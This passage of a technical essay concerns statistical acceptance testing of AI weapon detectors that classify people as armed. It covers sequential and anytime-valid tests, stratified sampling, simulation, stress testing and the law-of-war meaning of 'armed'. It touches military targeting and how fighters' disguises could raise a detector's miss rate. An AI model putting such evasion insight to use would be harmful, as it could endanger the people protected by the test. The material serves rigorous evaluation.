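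A third option is to make no decision. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for comparing how often two robot control programs succeed. Robot trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene each time, and researchers typically run only 10 to 60. Testers set a maximum number of trials in advance, and if the evidence is still weak when they reach it, they don't conclude that either program is better. The method took up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. A force that buys weapon detectors should treat "no decision" as "not accepted yet". Otherwise, a system could be accepted without enough evidence just because testing reached the maximum.

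The Department of Defense handbook advises managers to plan costs and schedules for the test's maximum length. At 40 encounters a day, testers would have to book 13 or 14 range days for the capped trial, though a good system would finish in about eight on average. Whether finishing early saves money depends on the contracts. If the range and the role-players cost the same either way, finishing early frees about five days but saves no money, and the testers might do better to use those days for more encounters.

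### The error rate after an early stop

The share of errors in a sequential trial is a biased estimate of the true error rate, because testers stop when the results look especially good or bad. Under the plan in the table, the observed rate is below 1.08% for every system that passes and above 1.08% for every system that fails, whatever their true rates. A system with a true rate of 2% that passes by luck will therefore have an observed rate of about half that or less. A system with a true rate of 0.5% passes with no errors 38% of the time, which gives it an observed rate of zero. If it fails by making three errors in the first 82 encounters, its observed rate is at least 3.7%.

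The ordinary error bound can also be too low. If a system passes with five errors in 656 encounters, the formula for a fixed plan gives a bound of 1.6%. The bound is about 2% when the calculation includes the system's five earlier chances to pass with fewer errors.

The Department of Defense handbook has separate tables of confidence limits for equipment that passes and equipment that fails. In one example, an aircraft component passes after 487 hours with five failures, an average of 97 hours between failures. The lower limit in the table is 52 hours with 80% confidence, while the formula for a fixed-length test would give 62 hours. A test report should therefore state the stopping rule next to the error rate, so that readers can tell which formula applies.

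### Checking an ordinary bound again and again

If testers without a sequential plan recalculate the ordinary 95% bound every evening and stop once it falls below the limit, they give the system repeated extra chances to pass. Extending the 299-encounter test after an error gives it only one. With nightly recalculation, a system whose true error rate is exactly at a limit of 1% has about a 12% chance of passing within 913 encounters, instead of 5%. If the trial had no limit on its length, the system would almost certainly pass eventually.

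Snyder and colleagues describe adding trials to a finished fixed test as a form of *p-hacking*, which means reanalysing or extending data until a wanted result appears. Wald's test does not prevent this if people ignore its boundaries. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that the test gives no guarantee to a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good.

A *confidence sequence* solves the problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. In a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing it only at one sample size chosen in advance. Testers using a confidence sequence can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason, including a budget cut. Statisticians call such methods *anytime-valid*.

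*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper about experiments on the inner workings of AI models, gives a simple way to build one. The method divides the 5% chance of being wrong among all the possible looks. The shares shrink from about 3% for the first look to about 0.03% for the tenth, and they never add up to more than 5%.

Another method uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the error rate is low. Suppose testers want to show that it is below 1% and expect it to be about 0.25%. The gambler starts with one dollar. Each correct label multiplies his money by 0.9975/0.99, a gain of about 0.76%, and each error costs him three-quarters of what he has. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is

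0.99 × (0.9975/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.25 = 1.

If the true rate is higher, he loses money on average. Under *Ville's inequality*, a gambler in a game that is fair or worse has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying his money by 20. Testers can therefore stop whenever he reaches 20 dollars and claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

Sequential testing supports the claim after 397 error-free encounters, or 582 with one error. The fixed plans need 299 and 473, so being free to stop at any time adds about 100 encounters. If the testers guess the likely error rate badly, the trial takes longer but the claim remains valid. The statistician George Barnard made the same point about sequential methods in 1946, in a passage that Wojton and colleagues quote.

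To get a full confidence sequence, testers run a separate game for every possible error rate and keep the rates at which the gambler has not yet won. *AdapBench* (2026) uses this method to end software speed tests early. The winning multiplier of 20 plays the same role as Wald's boundary. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), which applies anytime-valid methods to spotting AI-generated video, describes these methods as a generalisation of Wald's test.

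Some confidence sequences are of little use for rare errors. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) decides when to stop sampling a language model's answers by adding a margin to the observed error rate. For 95% confidence, the margin after n answers is

√[ln(40 log₂(2n)) ÷ (2n)].

The margin depends on the number of answers but not on the number of errors, so it has to be wide enough for error rates near 50%, where results vary most. Bringing this bound below 1% would therefore take about 32,000 error-free encounters, compared with 397 using the gambler's method. Testers of weapon detectors should choose a method that gives a tighter bound when errors are rare, because results vary little in that case.

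Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use betting to decide when developers have tested an AI system enough to release it. Their method bounds the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. They tried it on records of real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. The bound held at every point up to session 3,000 in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated trials, compared with the 95% that the theory guarantees. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

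This would be a useful addition to a test of a weapon detector, but it does not measure the error rate. Once testers have seen the software mistake one hoe for a rifle, the same mistake with another hoe does not count as a new kind of failure, even if the software labels every farmer with a hoe as armed.

Li and colleagues also tried a version in which a language model scores the sessions and a person checks a sample of its scores. This cut human checks from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. On a test range, the extra sessions would outweigh the savings, because staging an encounter costs far more than looking up what the role-player was carrying. The method could make sense for hours of recorded street video, where finding out who was armed is the main expense.

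### What can go wrong on a range

A sequential trial can end after a few encounters, so its result depends heavily on which ones come first and how similar they are. Suppose a bad system always mislabels one person in 50, perhaps because of his build, and never mislabels anyone else. Each role-player walks past ten times in a row, and the testers count each walk as a separate encounter. The system will be accepted if it labels the first 20 people correctly. The chance of that is 67%, so the consumer's risk is 67% instead of 5%. Testers can avoid this by using each role-player once or by scoring all his walks as one result.

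The error rate also has to stay the same throughout the trial, which it will not do if testers group similar encounters together. For example, a system might mislabel 0.1% of unarmed people by day and 3.9% at night, or 2% overall if half of the encounters take place at night. If testers run all the daytime encounters first, the system has at least an 82% chance of passing before the first night encounter. A fixed plan of 523 encounters in the same order would at least include some at night. The simplest remedy is to put the encounters in random order. Where that is impractical, testers can arrange them in small blocks with the same mix of conditions and check the total only at the end of each block.

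The running total also should not influence the choice of the next encounter. If a system needs only ten more correct labels to pass, a team that is behind schedule may be tempted to bring forward people with empty hands. In clinical trials, a separate committee often reviews the interim results, and a range trial could similarly withhold the total from the people who run the schedule.

Li and colleagues show that testers can change the mix of cases during a trial, for example to study difficult ones more closely, if they know the probability of choosing each case and weight the results accordingly. If night encounters make up 10% of real use but 50% of the trial, each error at night counts as 0.2 errors and each error by day as 1.8. Accurate weights require accurate figures for real use, which a force may not have.

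They also point out that no stopping rule can work if the error rate may change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because past results contain no information about future ones. A software update can cause such a change. Suppose a version with an error rate of 0.5% gets through 150 encounters without an error, and the developer then installs an update with a rate of 2%. If the testers keep the old total, the update needs only 44 more correct labels to pass and has at least a 41% chance of doing so. The testers should restart the total at zero after every update and, as with the withheld dataset, limit how many times a developer may try.

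## Can rare cases be staged or simulated often enough?

Suppose 2% of the unarmed people in a system's view are carrying something that looks like a weapon on its sensor. Testing the system on a random sample of 299 unarmed people, with no errors, is enough to bound its error rate for unarmed people at 1%, but the sample will contain only about six of these ambiguous cases. If the system labels all six correctly, its error rate on such cases could still be as high as 39%.

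A system can label 40% of unarmed people carrying a tripod, a hoe or a length of pipe as armed and still meet a 1% limit on its overall rate of false armed labels. If 200 of the 10,000 unarmed people in a market are carrying such objects, and the system mislabels no one else, it wrongly labels 80 people as armed, which is a rate of 0.8%.

To meet 299 ambiguous cases by chance, testers would need about 14,950 encounters, or 374 range days at 40 encounters a day. They would spend nearly all of that time on people with empty hands or shopping bags, which would reveal almost nothing about how the system classifies people carrying hoes. In *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025) found a similar effect when testing whether a measured quantity is linked to a rare event. In one simulation, they kept the number of rare events at 100 and raised the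 total sample from 200 to 2,000. The chance of detecting the link levelled off well below 100%, because it depended on the number of rare events and hardly at all on the total.

### Testing each stratum separately

On a range, testers can make ambiguous encounters more common by giving more role-players hoes to carry. In *stratified testing*, they divide encounters into strata, such as ambiguous and ordinary ones, and test each stratum with its own sample. Staging 299 ambiguous encounters takes about eight range days instead of 374. The correct label depends on what the role-player is actually carrying, even if nobody could tell from the image.

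To get an overall rate, testers multiply the error rate in each stratum by its *weight*, the share of encounters in real use that belong to it, and add up the results:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

In a toy example from Wiesbrock, two testers of the same program report accuracies of 94% and 86% because one used mostly pictures of cats and the other mostly pictures of dogs. Weighting their results by the real ratio of cats to dogs in Germany gives both testers 90.7%.

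Testers can avoid weights by setting the same limit for every stratum. If a system mislabels at most 1% of people in ambiguous cases and at most 1% in ordinary ones, it mislabels at most 1% in any mixture of the two. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 error-free encounters of each kind, or 598 in total, because a system that exceeds the limit in either stratum then has at most a 5% chance of passing that stratum's test. However, perhaps no system can pass both tests. A buyer who would accept more errors on people holding hoes than on people with empty hands still needs the weights.

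The error rate in a stratum also depends on the mix of cases inside it. Suppose testers divide 299 ambiguous encounters about equally among ten objects, and the system always mislabels people with fishing rods but makes no other errors. Its error rate in the stratum would be about 10%. On a riverbank where half the ambiguous objects are fishing rods, it would be 50%. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing a class until every case in it is about equally likely to cause an error, but he concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. Bounding the error rate at 1% for each of the ten objects separately would take 2,990 error-free encounters, or 75 range days.

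### How common are the ambiguous cases?

The total error rate can depend heavily on the weight given to ambiguous cases. Suppose the system that fails in 40% of ambiguous cases mislabels 120 people in 299 staged ambiguous encounters and nobody in 1,000 ordinary ones. For 95% confidence in the total, the testers can calculate each stratum's upper bound at 97.5% confidence, which gives 46% for ambiguous cases and 0.37% for ordinary ones. The table combines these bounds for a weight that the testers know only to be between 1% and 10%.

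| Ambiguous cases as a share of encounters with unarmed people | Estimated overall rate | Upper bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.9% |

The same results support a limit of 1% if the weight is 1%, but fall far short of supporting it if the weight is 10%. More testing on the range would not show which weight is right, because range tests can't measure how many people carry hoes where the system will be used.

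Uncertainty about the weight matters much less when the system handles ambiguous cases nearly as well as ordinary ones. If a better system mislabelled six of the 299 people with ambiguous objects, its bound for that stratum would be 4.3%. The overall bound would range only from 0.4% to 0.8%, and the system would meet the limit at every weight in the table. Improving the software on ambiguous cases can therefore substitute for finding out how common they are.

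Measuring the weight is easier than measuring an error rate if the force can watch the place. An analyst can count people with long, thin objects in video from a drone or a street camera without finding out what each object is. If 20 out of 1,000 different people carry one, the 95% confidence interval for the weight is 1.2% to 3.1%. With a weight of 3.1%, the overall bound for the system in the table is 1.8%.

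The weight refers to unarmed people, but the analyst making such a count cannot tell who is unarmed in an ambiguous case. Counting everyone with an ambiguous object as unarmed makes the weight too high, which is the safer mistake for a limit on false armed labels. The weight may also be many times higher at harvest than in a February count. It depends on the sensor and the distance too, since a hoe that is obvious at 100 metres may be ambiguous at 400.

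A force may have no video of an area before it arrives. It might learn from local residents, aid workers or farm statistics which tools people use and in which months, but not how often those tools would pass a camera. The people best able to supply that figure may live under enemy control.

Wagenman, Thorsen and colleagues (2009) dealt with this problem for vehicles in *Comparison of Classification Algorithms on MSTAR Data Using Risk-Based Empirical Statistics*. They warned that the frequency of each type of target in the field may be "extremely unpredictable", so they replaced the single figure with a probability distribution based on expert opinion. They drew frequencies from it at random, calculated the loss from the classifier's errors each time, and preferred the threshold with the lowest sum of typical loss and variability.

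The same approach can correct a misleading best guess. Suppose experts think a weight of 2% is most likely, with extremes of 1% and 10%. With a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from 1% to a peak at 2% and falls in a straight line to 10%, the average weight is 4.3%. A system that errs in 40% of ambiguous cases meets the 1% limit at the most likely weight, but breaks it if the weight exceeds 2.5%, which has a probability of 78% under this distribution. That probability is only as reliable as the experts' judgment, and a test report should label it as opinion, not measurement.

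### Importance sampling

Stratified testing works when testers can sort encounters into a few classes. But range, light, angle and blur vary continuously, and a simulator can combine them in endless ways. *Importance sampling* handles this by giving each case its own weight.

According to *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), plain random sampling takes about 1/p draws to produce one event with probability p, so an error with a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 10,000 simulated encounters to appear once. Importance sampling draws cases from a different distribution, in which difficult ones are more common. If p(x) is the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, each error counts as p(x)/q(x) errors. The estimated rate from N cases is

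(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the errors.

For example, if ambiguous objects make up 2% of real encounters and 50% of the test, each error on an ambiguous object counts as 0.04 errors. In a test of 600 cases with 120 such errors and no others, the estimated error rate in real encounters is 120 × 0.04 ÷ 600, or 0.8%.

Reweighting recovers the true rate only if testers know p(x) and the test distribution includes every kind of case in which the system fails. The first condition brings back the problem of the unknown weight. As an example of the second, if the simulator contains no fishing rods, testers cannot discover through reweighting that the system mistakes them for rifles.

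Even a case that the simulator includes may appear too rarely. Suppose people with fishing rods make up 1% of real encounters and 0.01% of simulated ones, and the system mislabels all of them. About 90% of simulations with 1,000 encounters will contain no fishing rods, and their estimates of the error rate will be one percentage point too low. A simulation that contains one will add ten percentage points for it, because the single error is counted 100 times to match how often fishing rods appear in reality. Hardly any individual estimate will be correct, although the estimates are correct on average. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes the general point that such estimates are unbiased but that confidence in them is hard to quantify when the number of simulations is limited.

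Adaptive methods begin with a broad sample and then draw more cases from the areas where failures occurred. They can miss failures elsewhere. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates this with an artificial problem that has three separate regions of failure. One adaptive method missed the third region, so its estimate was biased compared with the true failure probability, which was known from 100 million plain random samples. The method proposed in the paper avoids this by continuing to draw some cases far from the failures already found. A tester of weapon detectors should likewise keep simulating people with every kind of object, even after finding that the detector misclassifies people carrying hoes.

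Another approach is to measure failures under harder conditions and use them to estimate the failure rate under normal ones. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies this approach to language models. In one example, the researchers altered a model so that it failed more often and collected 124 failures in 1,024 answers. They used those answers to estimate the lower rate they were interested in, both by reweighting the failures and by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. They report the straight-line estimate and use the reweighted one as a check, because reweighting misses failures that the altered model rarely produces and becomes unreliable when a few failures carry most of the weight.

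For a weapon detector, the harder condition might be greater distance. If the system mislabels 16% of people with hoes at 400 metres and 4% at 300, extending a straight line through the logarithms of these error rates gives a prediction of 1% at 200 metres and 0.25% at 100. The prediction will be too low if some hoes look like rifles even at close range, because the error rate will then stop falling. To check, testers would have to stage the encounters at 100 metres that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

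### Searching for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for likely ways a system can fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018), a learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulation and receives a reward for causing a failure, with a larger reward for a more probable chain of events. The algorithm needs no access to the system's internal workings. Lee used this method to test a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, searching for the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide.

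*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) extends adaptive stress testing to neural networks that work from images, and lets the algorithm alter those images. To test a weapon detector, the algorithm could start with an image of a man carrying a hoe and adjust the light, the blur and the angle of the handle until the detector labelled him armed. Its rewards would favour ordinary conditions, such as light haze, over very unlikely ones.

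Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. After a software update, testers could use it to search for unarmed people whom the new software labels armed but the old software labelled correctly, and then stage those encounters on the range.

The search can waste effort. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tends to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided and to rediscover the same types of failure. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search's rewards. An algorithm testing a weapon detector might similarly darken every image until nobody could tell a hoe from a rifle. Testers can prevent this by limiting the search to conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

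A search like this produces a list of failures but no error rate. If the algorithm tries 10,000 images and the detector fails on 3,000 of them, the 30% measures how well the algorithm searches. The algorithm chose each image based on the results from earlier ones, so the images are not a random sample, and testers usually don't have the p(x)/q(x) needed to correct for this.

Koren and Corso (2020) note in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that no other failure can be more probable than the most likely one. But this bound applies to each failure separately. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion and a million others are almost as likely, the total probability of failure is about one in a thousand. The search may also miss the most likely failure, in which case even the bound on individual failures is wrong.

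Testers can still use the list to estimate a failure rate. They use it to decide which cases to make more common, fix the new distribution, and draw a fresh random sample from it for importance sampling. They do not count the failures found in the search towards the estimate. If the force has no figures for how common those cases are in real use, the list is still useful because each entry is a fault the developer can try to correct or an encounter testers can stage.

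### Simulated people and synthetic images

A computer can produce thousands of simulated people with hoes in an afternoon, so simulation seems to remove the limit that range days place on testing. It also records exactly who is armed, which eliminates mistakes in the clerk's log. However, the system may not make the same errors on simulated people as on real ones.

The Department of Defense testing manual requires simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions. It also requires that simulations used to complement live data be verified, validated and accredited. Verification checks that the simulator works as its designers intended. Validation compares it with the real world, and accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for a particular purpose. The manual directs testers to focus on how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and the environment. Test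 plans must also specify which data are real and which are synthetic.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, reports that detectors trained on synthetic images often perform significantly worse on real ones. It attributes the gap to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor, background complexity and scene layout.

*A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) compares how well a detector finds vacuum pump parts in synthetic and real images. The detector, trained only on synthetic images, found 98.54% of the parts in other synthetic images but only 75.49% of those in 53,569 real ones. The share it missed was therefore about 17 times as high in the real images (24.5% instead of 1.5%). The researchers suspect reflections from the metal surfaces, which are hard to render accurately. Precision fell much less, from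 99.46% to 97.38%, so a tester who checked only precision would have missed most of the problem.

This result may not apply to people, since the detector was tested on pump parts. It also had an unusual advantage on the synthetic test because it had learned from the same kind of images. A detector trained on real video might do worse on synthetic people than on real ones, and the simulation would then exaggerate its errors. Testers cannot assume that a detector will do better in simulation than on real images, or that it will do worse.

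According to *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), rendered thermal images differ from real ones in how heat spreads, how brightness levels are compressed and how much sensor noise appears. These differences could matter a great deal for detecting weapons. A rifle carried against the body for an hour is warmer than one from a cold vehicle, and a renderer that gives both the same temperature may make rifles too easy or too hard to see.

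*Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes software that converts colour photographs into thermal images. A detector trained on the converted images scored 0.9613 out of 1 when its box had to overlap the animal only roughly. When the scoring required a closer fit, scores fell more for detectors trained on synthetic images than for those trained on real ones. The researchers attribute this to the more authentic outlines in real thermal images. Accurate outlines may matter more for classifying people as armed than for detecting animals, because the outline of a long, thin object may be the only way to tell a rifle from a hoe.

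Researchers can measure how closely synthetic images resemble real ones by comparing the distribution of pixel brightness, the fine texture, the sharpness of edges, or the more abstract features that a neural network extracts. These measures can expose a poor simulator, but a good score does not prove that the detector will make the same errors on synthetic images as on real ones. A synthetic image can match a real one in nearly every pixel and still differ in the few that show a gun barrel.

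A more direct way to validate the simulator is to film real people with ambiguous objects, recreate each encounter in simulation, and compare the detector's labels case by case. Comparing only the overall error rates could hide a serious mismatch. The detector might have a 5% error rate in both settings but mistake hoes for rifles in the real footage and tripods for rifles in the simulation.

This comparison also limits what the simulator can add. Suppose the detector makes no errors on 299 real encounters with ambiguous objects or on their simulated copies, and testers then run a million more simulated encounters without an error. Based on the real encounters alone, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. The million simulated ones lower that figure only if the simulator also reproduces errors too rare to have appeared in the 299, and the validation had no such errors to compare. Simulation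 is therefore more useful for finding failures, and for estimating how they vary with range or light, than for proving that the error rate is very low.

### Cases nobody listed

Stratified tests and simulations include only the cases their designers thought to include. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) argues that there will always be a gap between the sampled data and real operating conditions, and that developers must give reasons for thinking the unknown cases add little risk.

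The *Good–Turing method*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. Suppose analysts watch 1,000 random encounters in the place of use and sort them into kinds, such as "hoe over the shoulder" or "rolled carpet under the arm". If 20 kinds occur exactly once, the estimate is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%.

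Of the 1,000 encounters, 20 are the only one of their kind. If the analysts picked one encounter at random, the chance that the other 999 included none of its kind would therefore be 20 in 1,000.

The estimate can be some way off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that in the worst case no method can have an average squared error below 0.25/n. For 1,000 encounters, this corresponds to a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery with AI, notes that the general error bounds shrink with the square root of the number of observations. One bound of this type, which holds whatever the true mix of kinds, adds

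(1 + √2) × √[ln(2/δ) ÷ n]

to the estimate, where δ is the chance of being wrong. For 1,000 encounters and 95% confidence it adds 14.7 percentage points, so up to about 17% of encounters could be of unseen kinds.

Analysts can do much better by fixing the list of kinds after the first 1,000 encounters and then watching another 1,000. Each new encounter has the same chance of being of a kind not on the list, so the formula for acceptance tests applies. The 95% upper bound on that chance is 2.9% if 20 of the new encounters are of unlisted kinds, and 0.3% if none are.

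Stratified tests need this figure because they have no stratum for unlisted kinds. If testers have staged every listed kind but 2.9% of encounters could be of other kinds, the system might mislabel everyone in those encounters. The upper bound on the overall error rate is then at least 2.9%, even if the system makes no errors on the listed kinds. A random sample of scored encounters avoids this problem because unlisted objects turn up in it as often as they do in life. Staged cases can therefore add to a random sample from the place of use but cannot fully replace it.

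The estimate is meaningless for a staged trial, because the testers choose how often each kind occurs. If they stage every kind ten times, no kind occurs exactly once, and the formula gives 0% unseen.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts divide the kinds. They will soon have seen "hoe" many times, but if they use kinds as narrow as "hoe over the left shoulder at dusk", far more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine-learning systems and makes this choice an explicit step, in which developers define kinds by the differences that affect reliability. It counts kinds that developers have seen too few times as well as those they have never seen. This suits weapon detectors, because labelling one fishing rod correctly is little evidence that a detector will label the next one correctly.

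Li and colleagues bounded the chance of a new kind of failure in coding agents, which is different from the chance of encountering a new kind of situation. A detector may handle a rolled carpet correctly the first time it sees one. It may also fail in a situation that everyone has listed, such as a man with a hoe at dusk.

### Modelling the place of use

Testers could calculate all the weights if they had a complete description of the place of use, with a probability for every combination of conditions. Wiesbrock's model for automatic trains is an attempt at such a description. Modellers estimate how often each condition occurs and describe how the conditions depend on one another. For example, snow falls only when it is cold, and urban lines have sharper curves than high-speed ones. Software combines these estimates and dependencies into one model and can pass test cases drawn from it to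 a simulator that turns them into images.

How often features occur together matters as much as how often each occurs. Suppose 10% of people in a district carry hoes and 10% wear long coats that hide part of what they carry. If the two are unrelated, 1% of people do both. If people wear coats only in winter and carry hoes only in summer, nobody does both at once. If people hoe on cold mornings, the share could be as high as 10%. A modeller who has only the two separate figures has to guess which case is closest to the truth.

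Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none, and cites earlier experiments in which rough statistical models gave better results than choosing combinations systematically without regard to their frequency. He shows how to build a model but does not compare a predicted error rate with one measured in service, and he says the next step is a detailed trial on a real AI system. Parts of the model are also placeholders. He gives every option for the movements of trains and cars the same probability, and ignores that drivers slow down near a crossing. A military modeller who did the same with a list of six objects, one of them a rifle, would be assuming that a sixth of the population is armed.

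Richard and colleagues doubt that this approach transfers easily to war. Developers of automated cars can state in advance which weather, roads and speeds a car is designed for. They argue that the setting of military command is "contested and resists comparable specification", and that it includes an adversary who tries to defeat the system. The AI agents they study, however, have a much more open-ended task than labelling people in images. Even for cars, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) leaves to future research how far the declared conditions cover the actual ones.

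The objection is weaker for false armed labels than for missed weapons. Farmers do not choose their tools to fool the software, so a force can measure the share of unarmed people who carry hoes, at least where it can observe them. War may suddenly change that share, as when families flee with their belongings tied to poles, but a new count can correct it. A probabilistic model is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating the rate of false armed labels, if the test report gives a range for each uncertain weight and states the season and area to which it applies. Richard and colleagues recommend a similar restriction for AI agents, limiting any claim of confidence to a specific role under stated assumptions.

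The rate of missed weapons depends on the behavior of people who want to fool the software. Suppose a system misses 2% of rifles carried openly, 30% of those wrapped in cloth and 60% of those hidden in a bundle of tools. If 90% of fighters carry their rifles openly, 8% wrap them and 2% hide them among tools, the overall rate is 5.4%. Once the fighters discover which method works best, the overall rate could approach 60%, even though the software and its error rate for each method have not changed. For missed weapons, a commander should therefore see the rate for each known disguise and plan for the highest.

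## What is the correct answer when the evidence is ambiguous?

When testers wrap a rifle in a blanket and hand it to a role-player, they know the right label is "armed". The software has only the image, which may look exactly like one of a man carrying tent poles in a blanket. If it labels the role-player unarmed, the testers record a missed weapon, although nobody could have told from that image that he was armed.

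The single word "armed" can hide three separate questions:

- What was the person carrying?
- What could anyone have concluded from the sensor data?
- Could soldiers lawfully attack the person?

The man in the example has a rifle, but the image doesn't show it. If he is a trader taking an old hunting rifle to market, soldiers aren't allowed to attack him even though he has a weapon. Testers have to decide whether to score labels against what the man is carrying, what the image shows, or whether soldiers may attack him, because the same label can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

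### Armed civilians and unarmed fighters

Under the law of war, soldiers may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, but they may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is the best-known attempt to define a "direct part". It sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to hurt people or destroy things that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of an operation that does. Its purpose must be to support one side against the other.

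Carrying a weapon does not by itself meet these conditions. A householder who fires at looters is armed but is not fighting for a side in the war. Someone with only a phone who tells a mortar crew where to aim does take a direct part in hostilities, and so does an unarmed driver who brings ammunition to the firing line. Melzer also treats people as members of an armed group's forces if their continuous role in the group is to fight, so the enemy may attack them even when they are unarmed. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who has surrendered, even if his rifle is still within reach.

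Armed civilians can be very common. *CENTCOM Releases Report on Apache Gun Camera Video From Iraq* (2010), a Military.com article, describes wartime Baghdad as full of militias, police out of uniform, thousands of security guards and ordinary citizens with AK rifles. Suppose 90 guards, policemen and householders in a district carry rifles, as do ten fighters, while five other fighters are unarmed. A perfect weapon detector would label 100 people armed, but soldiers could lawfully attack only ten of them on sight. It would also correctly label the other five fighters unarmed.

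Lawyers also disagree about who may lawfully be attacked. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's non-binding guidance with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. Under the guidance, a civilian who occasionally takes part in attacks regains protection after each one. The American manual rejects this "revolving door" for people who take part repeatedly. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, objected in *Opportunity Lost* (2010) that the guidance treats state forces and armed groups unequally, because a cook in a state's army is a lawful target while a cook in an armed group remains a civilian. Two competent lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the same man is a lawful target, even if they knew everything about him.

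When soldiers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires them to treat the person as one. The Defense Department added a similar presumption to its manual in 2023. The presumption governs what soldiers may do while in doubt. It does not show whether the person is armed, so testers cannot use it as ground truth. If they scored every ambiguous case as "unarmed", a system that missed every wrapped rifle would get a perfect score on those cases.

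A test of a weapon detector can score only how well it judges whether people are armed. The test report should avoid calling people "hostile" or "targets", since a commander could mistake those words for a legal finding.

### Images that fit both answers

Suppose 1,000 people, 300 with rifles and 700 with shovels, stand 600 metres from a camera and all produce the same image of a figure holding something long and thin. Software that labels everyone unarmed makes 300 mistakes, which is the lowest average any method can achieve. Software that labels everyone armed makes 700. Labelling 30% of them armed at random makes 420 on average, because it labels 210 people with shovels as armed and misses 210 people with rifles.

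The *irreducible error*, or Bayes error, is the lowest error rate that any software could reach with a given sensor. For a single image, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of q and 1 − q, where q is the share of armed people among everyone who produces that image. Averaging this rate over all the images the sensor produces gives the irreducible error.

The lowest error rate is not necessarily the best aim, because in this example it means missing every rifle. Labelling everyone armed would find all 300 rifles but would also produce 700 false armed labels. A buyer should prefer that only if missing one rifle is worse than about 2.3 false armed labels.

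If the software cannot distinguish people carrying rifles from people carrying shovels, it cannot meet strict limits on both types of error. If it labels a share t of these people armed, it wrongly labels a share t of those with shovels as armed and misses a share 1 − t of those with rifles. The two error rates always add up to 100%.

The same problem arises in a milder form when only some of the images are identical. If 20% of the armed people in a stratum and 20% of the unarmed people produce indistinguishable images, the two error rates for the stratum add up to at least 20%. Retraining cannot then bring each error down to a required maximum of 1%. The buyer has to relax the requirement, improve the sensor or let the software decline to answer.

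The error is irreducible only for the data the sensor recorded. A camera at 200 metres might show the shovel's blade, and ten more seconds of video might show the man digging. A test report should therefore record the viewing conditions for each ambiguous case as well as the object, for example "shovel at 600 metres, seen for two seconds".

A mistake by one system does not prove that an image is ambiguous. In *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*, Ralph, Eaton and colleagues (2007) ran two target detectors on 80 infrared images. The detectors had similar overall scores but failed on different images, so some images that one detector got wrong contained enough information for the other to get right.

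The researchers also tried to predict each detector's results from measurements of the images, such as contrast and clutter. For one detector, these measurements explained 54% of the variation in how many targets it found. Adding how much each image differed from the training images raised this to 80%. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to have come from the detector's training, which a developer can improve. The 80% figure may be too high, because the researchers had only 80 images and many measurements to choose from. For the other detector, the best model explained just 23% of the variation.

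Testers can look for true ambiguity by filming the same actor walking the same path twice, once with a rifle and once with a shovel. Several detectors and human observers then try to pick out the rifle in each pair of videos. If even the best detector or observer succeeds in only 50 of 100 pairs, the images probably contain little useful information, though that detector or observer's true success rate could still be as high as 59%.

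### Staged truth and panels of annotators

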